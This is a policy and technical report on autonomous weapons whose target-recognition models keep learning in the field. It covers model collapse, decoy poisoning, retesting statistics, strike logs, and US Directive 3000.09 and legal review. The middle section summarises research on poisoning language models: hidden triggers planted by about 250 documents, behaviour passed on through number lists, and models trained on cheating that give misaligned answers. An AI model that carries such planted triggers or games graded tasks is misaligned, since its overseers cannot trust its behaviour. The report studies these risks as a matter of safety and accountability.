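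A second type of detector quickly got worse once it began training on its own labels. The researchers tried confidence cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.8, but none helped. The damage was worst for rare objects. Detectors that were already poor at recognising trucks and buses became more likely to label them confidently as cars. Ambulances are rarer than army trucks on most battlefields, so a weapon with the same fault might come to label ambulances as army trucks, and anyone monitoring its confidence scores would see them rise.

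Self-training can also help. In the same experiments, several other detectors gained between 1 and 5 points from it. *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026) reports a more careful method, whose score fell only from 47.4 to 46.9 when 60% of the initial boxes were disturbed. However, about 92% of the labels it relied on were right from the start, and the disturbance changed the position and size of the boxes but not the names attached to them. This shows that the method tolerates inaccurate boxes, whereas an enemy's disguise leads the model to attach the wrong name.

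### Collapse over a long deployment

Test-time adaptation updates a model on each new batch of images. The usual loss is the *entropy* of the model's answer,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. If it gives "tank" 90% and "lorry" 10%, the entropy is 0.33. At 99% and 1%, it is 0.06. The software can calculate this without knowing the right answer, which makes the method attractive for a drone with no radio link.

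But a model that labels every image "tank" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. As errors build up over a long deployment, a model can drift towards this useless solution and assign almost every image to a few classes. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested the leading adaptation methods on a very long stream of images whose distortions kept changing. All but one eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Restoring the original weights at regular intervals worked as well as or better than the best of these methods.

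*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports results for newer methods on the same benchmark, in which one distortion gradually fades while another takes over. The table shows the percentage of images the model identified correctly with some of these methods.

| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
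| PALM | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, full reset at fixed intervals | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, partial reset when predictions narrow | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Depending on the method, adaptation can add a lot of accuracy or destroy nearly all of it. ETA is perhaps the most worrying case for a weapon, because it helps on the easy stream and collapses on the hard one, so a tester who tried it only in mild conditions would approve it. When Lim and colleagues tracked ETA's predictions for ten classes on the hard stream, their variety dropped abruptly, and by the end the model assigned no images to any of the ten.

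The partial reset in the last row is Lim and colleagues' own method. It measures how heavily the model's predictions concentrate on a few classes, and when the concentration rises above its usual level, it restores the layers nearest the output. They acknowledge that without labels, nobody can distinguish a collapsed model from a normal one whose input contains many objects of the same kind. A drone above a column of tanks, for example, should report mostly tanks. In their experiments, unnecessary resets did more good than harm, but a drone that reset itself halfway through an attack could still lose what it had just learned about a disguise.

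Researchers also disagree about how well resets work. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that on the hard stream, with a network called a vision transformer, every method that used resets did worse than ROID without them. Lim and colleagues, using the same benchmark and type of network, found that regular resets raised ROID's score from 14.3% to 25.7%. Their score for ROID without resets varied by about 8 points between runs, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even a successful reset only restores the original model, so if the enemy's new disguise defeats that model, the weapon is no better off than before it learned.

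Not every method collapses, at least in short tests. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no sign of collapse in three methods over 256 batches of images with six alternating distortions. One method improved from 74.4% to 76.4% when a type of noise returned after a long gap. Lim and colleagues followed their models for much longer, up to 110,000 batches. If a batch were 64 frames from a camera that takes 30 a second, 256 batches would cover nine minutes and 110,000 would cover 65 hours. A method that is stable for the length of a drone flight could therefore still collapse during a submarine patrol, where learning would be most useful.

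### When the enemy supplies the data

A decoy affects a weapon with a fixed model only while the decoy is in view, but a weapon that learns in the field may train on data from the decoy and keep the error in its weights after the decoy is gone. If drones share their updates, the error can spread to drones that never encountered the decoy.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) says these methods are vulnerable because they train on whatever unlabelled data arrives, so anyone who can influence the data can influence the model. The paper also argues that a realistic attacker would rather cause a few chosen errors than a general breakdown, because chosen errors are harder to notice. A weapon attacked this way could misidentify one kind of vehicle while its overall accuracy stayed normal.

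*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) measured the effect of poisoned data on models that sort small, distorted pictures into ten classes. A frozen model got about 44% of them wrong. TENT, one of the simplest adaptive methods, got about 20% wrong on clean data and 74% on poisoned data. Two methods with stronger safeguards, CoTTA and ROID, stayed below 21% under every attack, less than half the frozen model's error rate. The paper concludes that earlier work had exaggerated the danger, partly because it gave attackers access to other users' data.

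These results are reassuring about general accuracy, but they would not reveal an attack aimed at one kind of object. The attackers in the experiment, however, could edit digital images directly and observe the model's outputs. An army has to put real objects in front of the weapon's camera and usually can't tell what the weapon has learned from them.

### Data that looks harmless

One defence would be to check field data before a weapon trains on it. This works only if checkers can recognise harmful data, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the same examples can be nearly harmless in one training set and harmful in another.

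Their simplest experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. They took 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch to one corner and labelled them all "7". They trained the network on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network misread only 9.8% of them as 7. Then they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, correctly labelled and without the patch, to the training data, and the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the extra volume did not cause the rise.

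This probably happened because every poisoned image contained both the patch and a digit from 0 to 4, so the network could associate the label "7" with either. In the clean images, the same digits appeared without the patch and were not labelled "7", so only the patch still predicted that label.

The other experiments used language models. In one, a model instructed to answer in German replied to requests from a user called Michael with 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German. A second model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When its training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists, it answered in German 72% of the time if the request mentioned Michael. In another experiment, the team trained a model on examples of cheating at graded tasks, with a prompt that asked it to cheat. When trained on these examples alone, it gave harmful or otherwise misaligned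 answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

Clarke and colleagues also summarise two findings from 2025. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes, regardless of the amount of clean training data. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated bird names, and the model began to behave like someone from the nineteenth century even on topics unrelated to birds.

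Most of this does not carry over directly to target recognisers. A detector outputs boxes, labels and scores, so it has no persona to change and no answers to give in another language. The confusion between two features that always appear together is more likely to carry over, because the digit reader is also an image classifier. For example, a drone might mistake a few lorries with an unusual tarpaulin for tanks and train on the error, with little effect at first. If it then labelled many plain lorries correctly and trained on those too, it might learn to associate the tarpaulin with tanks and start to misidentify buses that carry one.

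Two drones could therefore train on the same bad images, and only one might become dangerous, depending on what else each had seen. This is an extrapolation from a very small network and a patch that researchers designed. Clarke and colleagues did not test any detector.

### What 3,000 trials are worth after an update

Testers cannot rule these failures out by inspecting the weights, so they have to test each new version. Statisticians have a simple rule for interpreting a series of cases in which no failure has occurred. After $n$ such cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk of failure is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

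This *rule of three* extends the earlier calculation, in which 3,000 clean trials supported a bound of 0.1%, to any number $n$ of independent trials. The upper bound $p$ is the failure rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. So a bound of 1% requires 300 clean trials, and 0.01% requires 30,000.

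An update changes the system the testers measured. If none of the old evidence counts for the new version, they have to run all 3,000 trials again. The table applies this to 50 drones over 30 days, at an invented price of $100 per trial.

| Arrangement | Versions in a month | Trials needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared release a week | 4 | 12,000 | $1.2 million |
| One shared update a day | 30 | 90,000 | $9 million |
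| Each drone updates itself daily | 1,500 | 4.5 million | $450 million |

A real trial on a range would probably cost far more than $100, and a simulated one far less. At one cent per simulated trial, even the trials in the last row would cost only $45,000. But the bound would apply to simulated scenes, and the weapon is learning because real scenes differ from what its developers expected.

Testing so many versions also lets more bad ones through. If all 1,500 had a true failure rate of 0.1%, about 75 of them (5%) would complete 3,000 trials without a failure.

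Old evidence is not always worthless, however. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, discuss how to use earlier knowledge when a test has produced no failures. A simple way to apply this idea to weapons is to count each old trial as a fraction $w$ of a new one:

$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n_{\text{new}} + w\,n_{\text{old}}}.$$

The weight $w$ given to old trials is 1 for an exact copy of the tested model and 0 for an unrelated one. If reviewers gave 3,000 old trials half weight, 1,500 new trials would be enough to restore the 0.1% bound.

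Justifying $w$ is the hard part. A good reason is that the update cannot affect the situation in question. For example, if a new add-on module runs only in snow and the original weights do everything else, the old tests without snow still count in full, provided that the switch between the two works. Similar weights before and after the update are not a good reason, since Nguyen and colleagues' detector lost 90% of its original score while its weights stayed almost the same.

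Testers can also run the new version on sensor recordings from the old trials, which takes some computing time. If it gives the same correct answers, those recordings count as evidence for the new version too. This works for testing recognition but not a whole flight, because a drone that makes a different decision flies somewhere else, where its sensors would pick up things that nobody recorded.

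### Reconstructing a strike

Suppose a drone that kept learning after approval destroys an ambulance. Investigators will want to run its camera frames through the exact weights it was using, then through the approved weights. If both versions identify the ambulance as a military truck, the fault was already there when the weapon was approved, and investigators should question the developers, testers and officials who passed it. If only the later version makes the mistake, the drone learned it in the field. Investigators then need to know which update caused it, which images the drone trained on and who allowed it to keep learning.

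With frozen weights, this is possible even if the strike destroyed the drone, because the other 49 carry identical models. If every drone has learned separately, another drone's model shows very little about what drone 17 would have done.

Good logs would restore most of what the investigators need. For each update, the drone would have to save:

- the complete new weights, with their hash and the time
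- the images it trained on, the labels it used and the source of each label
- the configuration in force, including thresholds and target lists

For each attack, it would also have to save the sensor frames and the scores. If every entry included the hash of the entry before it, nobody could alter an old entry without breaking the chain. At 3 megabytes per version, all 1,500 versions of the weights would take up only 4.5 gigabytes. Saving the weights is safer than recalculating them later from the images, because some chips add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding slightly each time.

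Making sure that the log survives is harder. A one-way munition destroys its own copy on impact. It can leave a record of earlier updates at the depot, but if it learns during its last flight, it has to transmit the new weights before it strikes, which it can't do if its communications are jammed.

A US Navy prototype includes part of this. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*. They designed it with tracking on aircraft carrier decks in mind, not weapons. It keeps a reserved set of weights alongside an active set that can learn. The active weights replace the reserved ones only if they meet performance and safety standards and a human supervisor approves, although operators can switch off the approval requirement. The system also logs its performance and any unusual incoming data. It has no labels for live images, so it cannot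 measure its accuracy on them and relies on confidence measures instead. After a strike, a log of this kind could show that the weapon's confidence scores were high, but not whether they were justified.

### Frozen models fail too

Experiments suggest that a frozen model also fails when conditions change, often worse than one that keeps learning. Goodman and colleagues trained a classifier on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It identified every digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Lim and colleagues' unadapted model was 16 points behind ROID on the easy stream. Drones running the same frozen model also share all its weaknesses, so a disguise that fools one fools every other, while drones that had learned separately might not all be fooled.

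Learning does not reliably solve the problem, though. When Goodman and colleagues let their system retrain itself, it kept up with digits that rotated slowly, but retraining made little difference when the digits rotated quickly. This matters because the military argument for learning in the field depends largely on enemies who change quickly.

Decoys, unfamiliar weather and misidentification affect both frozen and learning weapons. Any retraining, including at a depot, risks forgetting and poisoned data. Nguyen and colleagues' detector, for example, lost its ability to detect large drones when it was retrained on a supercomputer. But depot staff can test the new version and keep the old one if the new one is worse. Learning on the platform adds three problems. The changed model is already in use before anyone can compare it with the old one, its errors can feed into its next update without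 anyone stopping them, and each weapon can go wrong in a different way.

A frozen model's faults at least stay the same until the next release. Once troops find that it mistakes a certain tractor for a tank, they can keep every copy away from farms. If the weapons learn in the field, only one of them may make that mistake, and it may no longer make it by its next flight.

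## When does US policy require a changed weapon to be reviewed again?

The main US rule, in Directive 3000.09, requires top officials to review a changed weapon again only if the change takes it outside what they originally approved. Smaller changes still need testing, but the Pentagon's test office has a lot of freedom to decide how much. These requirements work tolerably well for software that people retrain at a depot. They are much harder to apply to a weapon that rewrites its own model, because the directive never mentions learning and requires approval of a changed version before troops use it.

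### Three signatures, twice

The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, sign both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining weapons, joins them for the second. The two approvals together are called the *senior review*.

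Before fielding, the three officials must verify that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, that operators can understand its limits, and that lawyers have completed a legal review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense (2023). A military laboratory therefore does not need a senior review to experiment with a weapon that learns.

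Many weapons never need one. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects
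- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects

The directive also excludes some weapons from its scope altogether, among them mines, even though landmines may fit its definition of an autonomous weapon.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for retraining. A drone that locks onto a tank its pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous, so its owner could retrain it every night without a senior review. A drone sent to find and destroy any tank in an area is autonomous. The directive's glossary partly settles how narrow a specific target group must be, which Just Security treats as unsettled. A particular formation of tanks counts as a group, but a general class of targets, or even one model of tank, does not. The glossary does not settle Just Security's harder example, in which a swarm sets out to attack a formation that scouts saw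 20 minutes earlier, finds that the tanks have scattered, and starts looking for them one by one.

The exemption also depends on what people intend the weapon to do. Suppose a semi-autonomous drone learned in flight to target a similar vehicle whenever it lost sight of the one its operator had chosen. It would then be selecting its own targets, but officials could still class it as semi-autonomous because nobody had intended it to do so.

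### What makes it a different weapon

Paragraphs 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a contain the test for modified weapons. They list five features:

1. the system's algorithms
2. its intended missions
3. the environments in which it is meant to operate
4. its intended targets
5. the countermeasures that its users expect from the enemy

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if any of these "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". It then needs both sets of signatures again, one before formal development and one before fielding.

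The directive provides no measure of "substantially". It sets no percentage of weights that may change and no permitted loss of accuracy. The second half of the test is easier to apply, because a reviewer can compare the change with what the first approval covers. Here are two invented approvals for the same drone:

- *Narrow:* version 4.2 of the recognition software may attack uncamouflaged tanks in eastern Europe.
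- *Broad:* image-recognition software, which the developer may retrain, may attack armoured vehicles, including disguised ones, in temperate or desert terrain.

A narrow approval and a broad one could both cover the same weights on the first day. If the developer retrains the model on desert photographs a month later, only the broad approval would cover the new version. Whoever drafts the first approval therefore largely decides how many later changes will need another.

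A flow chart in the directive leaves out the part about scope. Its version of the test is only whether the weapon is "not substantially different from what was previously approved". The chart and the directive's paragraphs could give different results if a developer replaced one kind of neural network with a completely different kind under a broad approval. The paragraphs presumably take priority, since the directive includes the chart only as an illustration and an aid.

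"System algorithms" is also a problem because, in machine learning, an algorithm can mean the training procedure, the structure of the network, or the finished network with its weights. Ordinary retraining leaves the first two unchanged but always changes the third, so under that meaning someone has to decide whether the change is substantial. Measuring how far the weights have moved would not help much, as Nguyen and colleagues' drone detector showed. Comparing what the old and new versions recognise and how often each is wrong would make more sense, but the directive does not specify this either.

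Gregory Allen of CSIS asked the Pentagon in 2022 to define retraining in the revised directive. The glossary published the next year defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but not retraining. The directive's rules do not mention machine learning, retraining or learning after fielding. The word "training" appears often, but it always refers to training people.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets the directive as requiring new tests after any change to a system's operating state, "for example, due to machine learning". That interpretation is sensible, but the directive itself doesn't include the machine learning example. It neither prohibits nor authorizes learning by a weapon. Lawfare notes that the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny, so a military service could submit a learning weapon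 for review like any other.

### Who decides that a change is substantial?

The service that owns a changed weapon is the first to decide whether it needs another review. The Department of Defense makes the heads of the army, navy and other components responsible for submitting any autonomous weapon "for which approval is required", so they have to work out which weapons those are. A working group of officials from the Pentagon's policy, legal, testing and other offices can advise them, but only if they ask.

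A service that relies on one of the four exemptions must document that decision before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a service to document a decision that its modified weapon is not substantially different. Under the directive, a service could retrain an approved weapon and conclude that nothing substantial had changed without recording that it had considered the question, though other Pentagon rules may require a record.

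The service that wants an update quickly also decides whether it needs a slow review. This matters in borderline cases, even if the service doesn't cheat. Commanders provide a partial check, because they must use each weapon consistently with its testing and approval, but they can only do that if they know what the approval covers.

Pentagon officials do not discuss which weapons have gone through senior review, DefenseScoop (2023) reported, so no public precedents show what "substantially" has meant in practice. Congress gets somewhat more information through an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which the law requires until the end of 2029.

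Practice may also differ from the written rules. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covered an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, which found that Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The surveyed projects included weapons for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage, whose software would need retraining when the enemy finds a new disguise. Those guidelines are separate from the senior review, so the finding is not evidence that anyone has skipped that review.

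### The duties that come with any change

Even if a change needs no new signatures, section 3.c of the directive requires "appropriate" verification and testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features still work. This also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so the drone that its owner retrains every night needs some form of testing every night. The director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's office for realistic weapons testing, directs this work with considerable discretion. The directive doesn't set a number of trials or a maximum error rate.

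The tests have to identify any new *operating states*. The glossary defines an operating state as a "variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and a *state transition matrix* as a matrix describing the system's ability to move from one state to another. A simple reusable drone might have this one:

| From | To search | To track | To attack | To return home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
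| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Return home | No | No | No | – |

If a programmer let the drone go straight from searching to attacking, the "No" in the first row would become a "Yes". The test director could then order new operational tests of the whole system. This is a good rule for ordinary software because it picks out the changes that matter most.

It works much less well for a neural network. Suppose the drone moves from tracking to attacking when the score for "tank" passes 0.80. A tank covered in tyres scores 0.30 before retraining and 0.85 afterwards, so the drone will now attack it. Every entry in the matrix stays the same, as it would if the drone had learned to give ambulances a "tank" score of 0.85.

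The definition can also be read very broadly. The list of a model's weights is a vector, and it arguably reflects the status of the system. Each update would then create a new operating state, and the directive requires "appropriate and tailored" testing of each new state, as the test director decides. The Congressional Research Service's reading leans this way. But the 50 drones that each update themselves daily would then create 1,500 new states in a month, more than anyone could test by hand. The narrow reading has a different problem, because it lets a learning weapon change what it attacks without creating any new state. The drafters probably intended neither result. The definition's wording has not changed since 2012, when few weapons designers were thinking about neural networks.

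Owners must also watch for changes that call for more testing. Paragraph 4.1.d(2) requires a monitoring regime, in place before fielding, that covers changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". The criterion for a new senior review applies only to modified versions of a weapon. If Russian-style tyres stop an unmodified drone from recognising tanks, the drone no longer does what officials approved it to do, but the criterion does not apply until developers retrain the drone to recognise them again. Monitoring partly compensates for this, because a change in the environment can trigger new tests even when the software is the same.

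### Weapons that must be easy to change

The Department of Defense wants to be able to change AI weapons quickly. Under section 3.b, testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, the three officials must also verify that testers have demonstrated reprogramming fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour discovered later.

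The directive requires that people be able to change the weapon quickly, but some changes need a senior review, which has no deadline and is unlikely to be quick. If each update had to wait a hypothetical 60 days for signatures and the enemy changed disguise every 30 days, the model would always be out of date. Rapid reprogramming is therefore useful only if nearly all updates stay within the original approval.

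This gives everyone involved a reason to write that approval broadly. But officials then know less about what they are approving, because they have test results only for the first version.

The two requirements fit together best if most reprogramming is correction. If tyres stop an approved weapon from finding tanks, for example, retraining restores the behaviour that officials approved. A new senior review is then needed only for changes to what the weapon is supposed to do. This division is reasonable, and it holds as long as someone knows the right behaviour and checks that the update restores it.

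Section 3.b leaves open who does the reprogramming, so a company selling a drone that learns could argue that its product meets the requirement better than any other because it updates itself fastest. But the clause on fielding concerns unintended behaviour that people have "observed or discovered", which implies that someone notices a fault and then has it corrected. On-platform learning can change a weapon's behaviour before anyone has noticed anything. The duty to test changes also applies even if the weapon can accept them within minutes.

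### Four changes put to the test

The table gives the most likely answer for an autonomous weapon that has already been through senior review. These answers are interpretations of the policy's text, because the Pentagon has published no decisions to compare them with.

| Change | Features that may differ | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on tanks with tyres | Algorithms, expected countermeasures | Probably not, if the approval covers disguised tanks |
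| Adding a new class of target | Targets, perhaps missions | Probably, unless the approval already covers that class |
| Moving to a new theatre | Environments, perhaps countermeasures | Depends on where the approval allows the weapon to operate |
| Continuous on-platform learning | Algorithms at first, then possibly the rest | Yes at some point, unless the approval covers the learning itself |

**Tanks with tyres.** The mission, terrain and targets stay the same when the enemy puts tyres on its tanks. If officials first approved the weapon on the expectation that the enemy would use camouflage and decoys in general, tyres are one more example. If the approval listed only nets and paint, the service has to decide whether tyres are substantially different from nets. Retesting is necessary in both cases, and it should include farm vehicles and rubbish heaps with tyres on them. If the new version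 attacked those much more often than the old one did, the argument for a new review would be stronger, because officials originally had to verify that the design took account of risks to non-targets.

**A new class of target.** Suppose a unit wants a drone approved for attacking tanks to attack military lorries as well. If the model already recognises lorries, this takes one new line in a configuration file and changes no weights. But it changes the intended targets, and many civilians drive similar-looking lorries, so a new senior review seems right. Retraining the model on tyres, however, may alter every weight and need no new signatures, so the hash of the weights is a poor guide to whether a new review is required. Adding another type of tank to an approval for "armoured vehicles" probably wouldn't require one. Adding people to the targets of an exempt base-defence system would end its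 exemption, which covers only objects.

A weapon approved for European farmland might be sent to the Pacific with the same software. The test for modified versions probably still applies, even though the weapon's owner could argue that nobody has modified it, because the test's list includes missions and environments, which can change while the code stays the same. Commanders must also use the weapon consistently with its approval, so they need a new approval if the existing one covers only Europe, but not if it is worldwide. Even with worldwide approval, someone should test the weapon on the new landscape, given how much Fang and colleagues' car detectors improved when they were adapted to Utah.

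**Continuous learning.** The directive compares a modified weapon with the one officials approved, not with the previous night's version, so a manufacturer cannot argue that each night's update is too small to be substantial. Small updates can add up to a large change. The toy recogniser lost its ability to recognise tanks during a week of corrections over farmland. If the same corrections were spread over 15 days, each of its three numbers would move by 0.05 a day. The score for an ordinary green tank would fall from 0.88 to 0.86 on the first day and never by more than 0.04 in a day, but on day 14 it would drop below one half and the weapon would stop recognising tanks.

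It is hard to say on which of those days the weapon became substantially different, and nobody is there to compare the versions. If it was day 10, the three officials should have approved that day's version before it was fielded, but the drone was using it as soon as it existed. A weapon that learns can therefore stop being covered by its approval during flight, before its owner has had any chance to request a new one.

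To get around this, a service could ask officials to include the learning in their original approval, and nothing in the directive prevents it from doing so. The officials would still have to verify that tests had assessed the weapon's reliability, and it is not obvious how to test versions that don't exist yet. Section 3.c would also still apply to every update, but it requires only "appropriate" testing and encourages automated tools, so the test director could perhaps accept a test that the weapon runs on itself. The directive also incorporates the department's AI principles, which require auditable methods and testing across a system's entire life. A drone that overwrites its old weights each evening would have trouble meeting these requirements.

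### How the rule changed in 2023

The first version of the directive dates from November 2012. The 2023 revisions are more than minor for weapons that change after approval, although Horowitz called them "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". The table compares the new text with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with small administrative edits made in 2017.

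| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified versions of an approved weapon | No test for when the old approval stops applying | New senior review if five features "substantially differ" and the weapon falls outside the old scope |
| Testing after a change | Verification and testing of any further change | "Appropriate" verification and testing, as the test director decides |
| Regression testing | Mandatory | Not mentioned; testers use the "best-available" methods |
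| New operating states | Integrated testing of each one | "Appropriate and tailored" testing, as the test director decides |
| Rapid reprogramming | Not mentioned | Testers must demonstrate it |
| Monitoring for changes that need more tests | Not mentioned | Required |
| Who may request a waiver | The three approving officials | Any one of four senior officials |
| Legal review under a waiver | Expressly still required | No such exception |

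The 2012 text required approval of certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It also barred commanders from modifying a weapon to operate outside the exempt categories without specific approval. But it did not specify whether an already approved weapon needed another review when it received new software, so it could be read as requiring a review for every patch or for none. The 2023 test is vague, but it specifies which features the services should compare.

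On testing, however, the 2023 revision loosened the requirements. *Regression testing* means rerunning earlier tests after a change to see whether anything that worked has stopped working. The 2012 directive required it and defined it to cover patches and even configuration changes. Such testing would catch much of the forgetting that happens when a model learns. The 2023 directive drops the term and leaves the method to the test director. This is partly justified, because a neural network has no fixed list of functions to retest, and simulation may find faults that the old tests would miss. But the revision replaced a definite duty with the test director's judgement shortly before changes to weapons software became much more frequent.

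The waiver also became easier to use. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence, the Pentagon's second-ranking official, can waive the senior review, with no time limit set by the directive. The 2012 version also allowed a waiver but kept the legal review in place. The 2023 version allows a waiver of everything in the section on senior review, including the requirement for a completed legal review. A separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews of new and modified weapons, so the change probably doesn't remove that duty, but under a waiver no senior official has to verify that anyone fulfilled it. The waiver also doesn't cover the duty to test changes.

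Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the directive as a whole does not adequately address the legal and accountability concerns about autonomous weapons, and the waiver lends some support to that criticism. An army is most likely to claim urgent need in the middle of a war, when the enemy has just defeated its weapons and it wants to field a hurried update. An independent review of the update would be most useful then, although delay would also do the most harm. The defence act for 2026 has since added a small safeguard by requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

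### The update ordered in 2026

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026. It gave the secretary of defence, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline for updating the directive. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reported in June that the Pentagon had already updated it, but added that its sources might be referring to an earlier revision. They probably were, because Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. As of early December, no 2026 text seems to be public, so the January 2023 version is the latest available. The Pentagon may have issued a new version without publishing it. If so, it had to inform the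 defence committees of Congress within 30 days and explain its reasons.

The order gives no instructions about modified weapons or learning. It calls for an update that accounts for "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and respects the chain of command. Much of the public advice concerns definitions. Just Security recommends that the Pentagon clarify what counts as a specific target group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets is a weapon system in its own right, even if it runs far from the drone that fires. If the Pentagon accepted this, retraining such software at a headquarters could require the same kind of review as retraining the drone's own software.

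Another part of the White House memorandum may matter more to weapons that learn. It instructs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. For central retraining, this fairly clearly means that a manufacturer could not send a new model straight to a front-line unit, as Ukrainian companies sometimes do with patches, without officials' agreement. The memorandum does not define "materially", which raises the same question as "substantially" in the directive.

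Read literally, the clause about adversaries rules out any learning weapon whose data an enemy can poison with decoys, because the enemy would be modifying the weapon without the government's knowledge. The drafters were more likely thinking of hackers and of suppliers who can switch off their products, and an agency could argue that safeguards in the learning process are enough. Still, anyone who wants approval for on-platform learning should expect to be asked about such poisoning.

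The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to draw up standard methods for testing national security AI, including for "conformity verification and sustainment". The memorandum does not define conformity verification, but checking that a fielded weapon still matches its approved version would be an obvious example. These methods could matter more than the directive, since they might finally specify what an "appropriate" test after a change involves. White House officials will review the methods first, and some may not become public.

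The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June, five days after the president signed the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon could then no longer change the process on its own, as it can now by rewriting its directive. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help reviewers judge how much risk a changed weapon adds.

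Two of the draft's requirements would be awkward for a weapon that learns by itself. It would have to keep records of its "target selection data and logic", which for a neural network presumably means saving each set of weights. It would also have to let human operators supervise it and intervene, but the best case for on-platform learning concerns weapons that are out of contact for weeks. Under the draft, the director of operational test and evaluation must check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but in the same year the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office would struggle to examine frequent updates even if the rules required it.

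In July these provisions were still a committee draft. To become law, they have to pass the full Senate and stay in the bill through negotiations with the House of Representatives, and the president has to sign the bill.

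## Does a weapon that has learned need a new legal review?

A changed US weapon may also need a new *legal review*, in which lawyers assess whether troops can use it lawfully. This duty is separate from the senior review and applies to far more weapons. No treaty or US rule settles whether a weapon that changes itself needs a new legal review. The most convincing answer is that it does if the learning affects what the weapon attacks or how much harm it is likely to cause. Lawyers would then have to assess the change before the weapon acted on it, and nobody has shown how to do that for a weapon that learns freely.

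### Article 36 and the states outside it

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that protects victims of international armed conflicts. Under Article 36, a state that has joined the treaty must determine, during the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The treaty doesn't prescribe a procedure. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises reviewers to examine a weapon together with the way troops will use it. A weapon with a very wide blast, for example, may be lawful in open country but not among civilians, and reviewers can attach conditions to its approval. They have to consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. A state could hardly use this limit to justify ignoring what a weapon learns on its own,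 since learning is part of that weapon's normal use.

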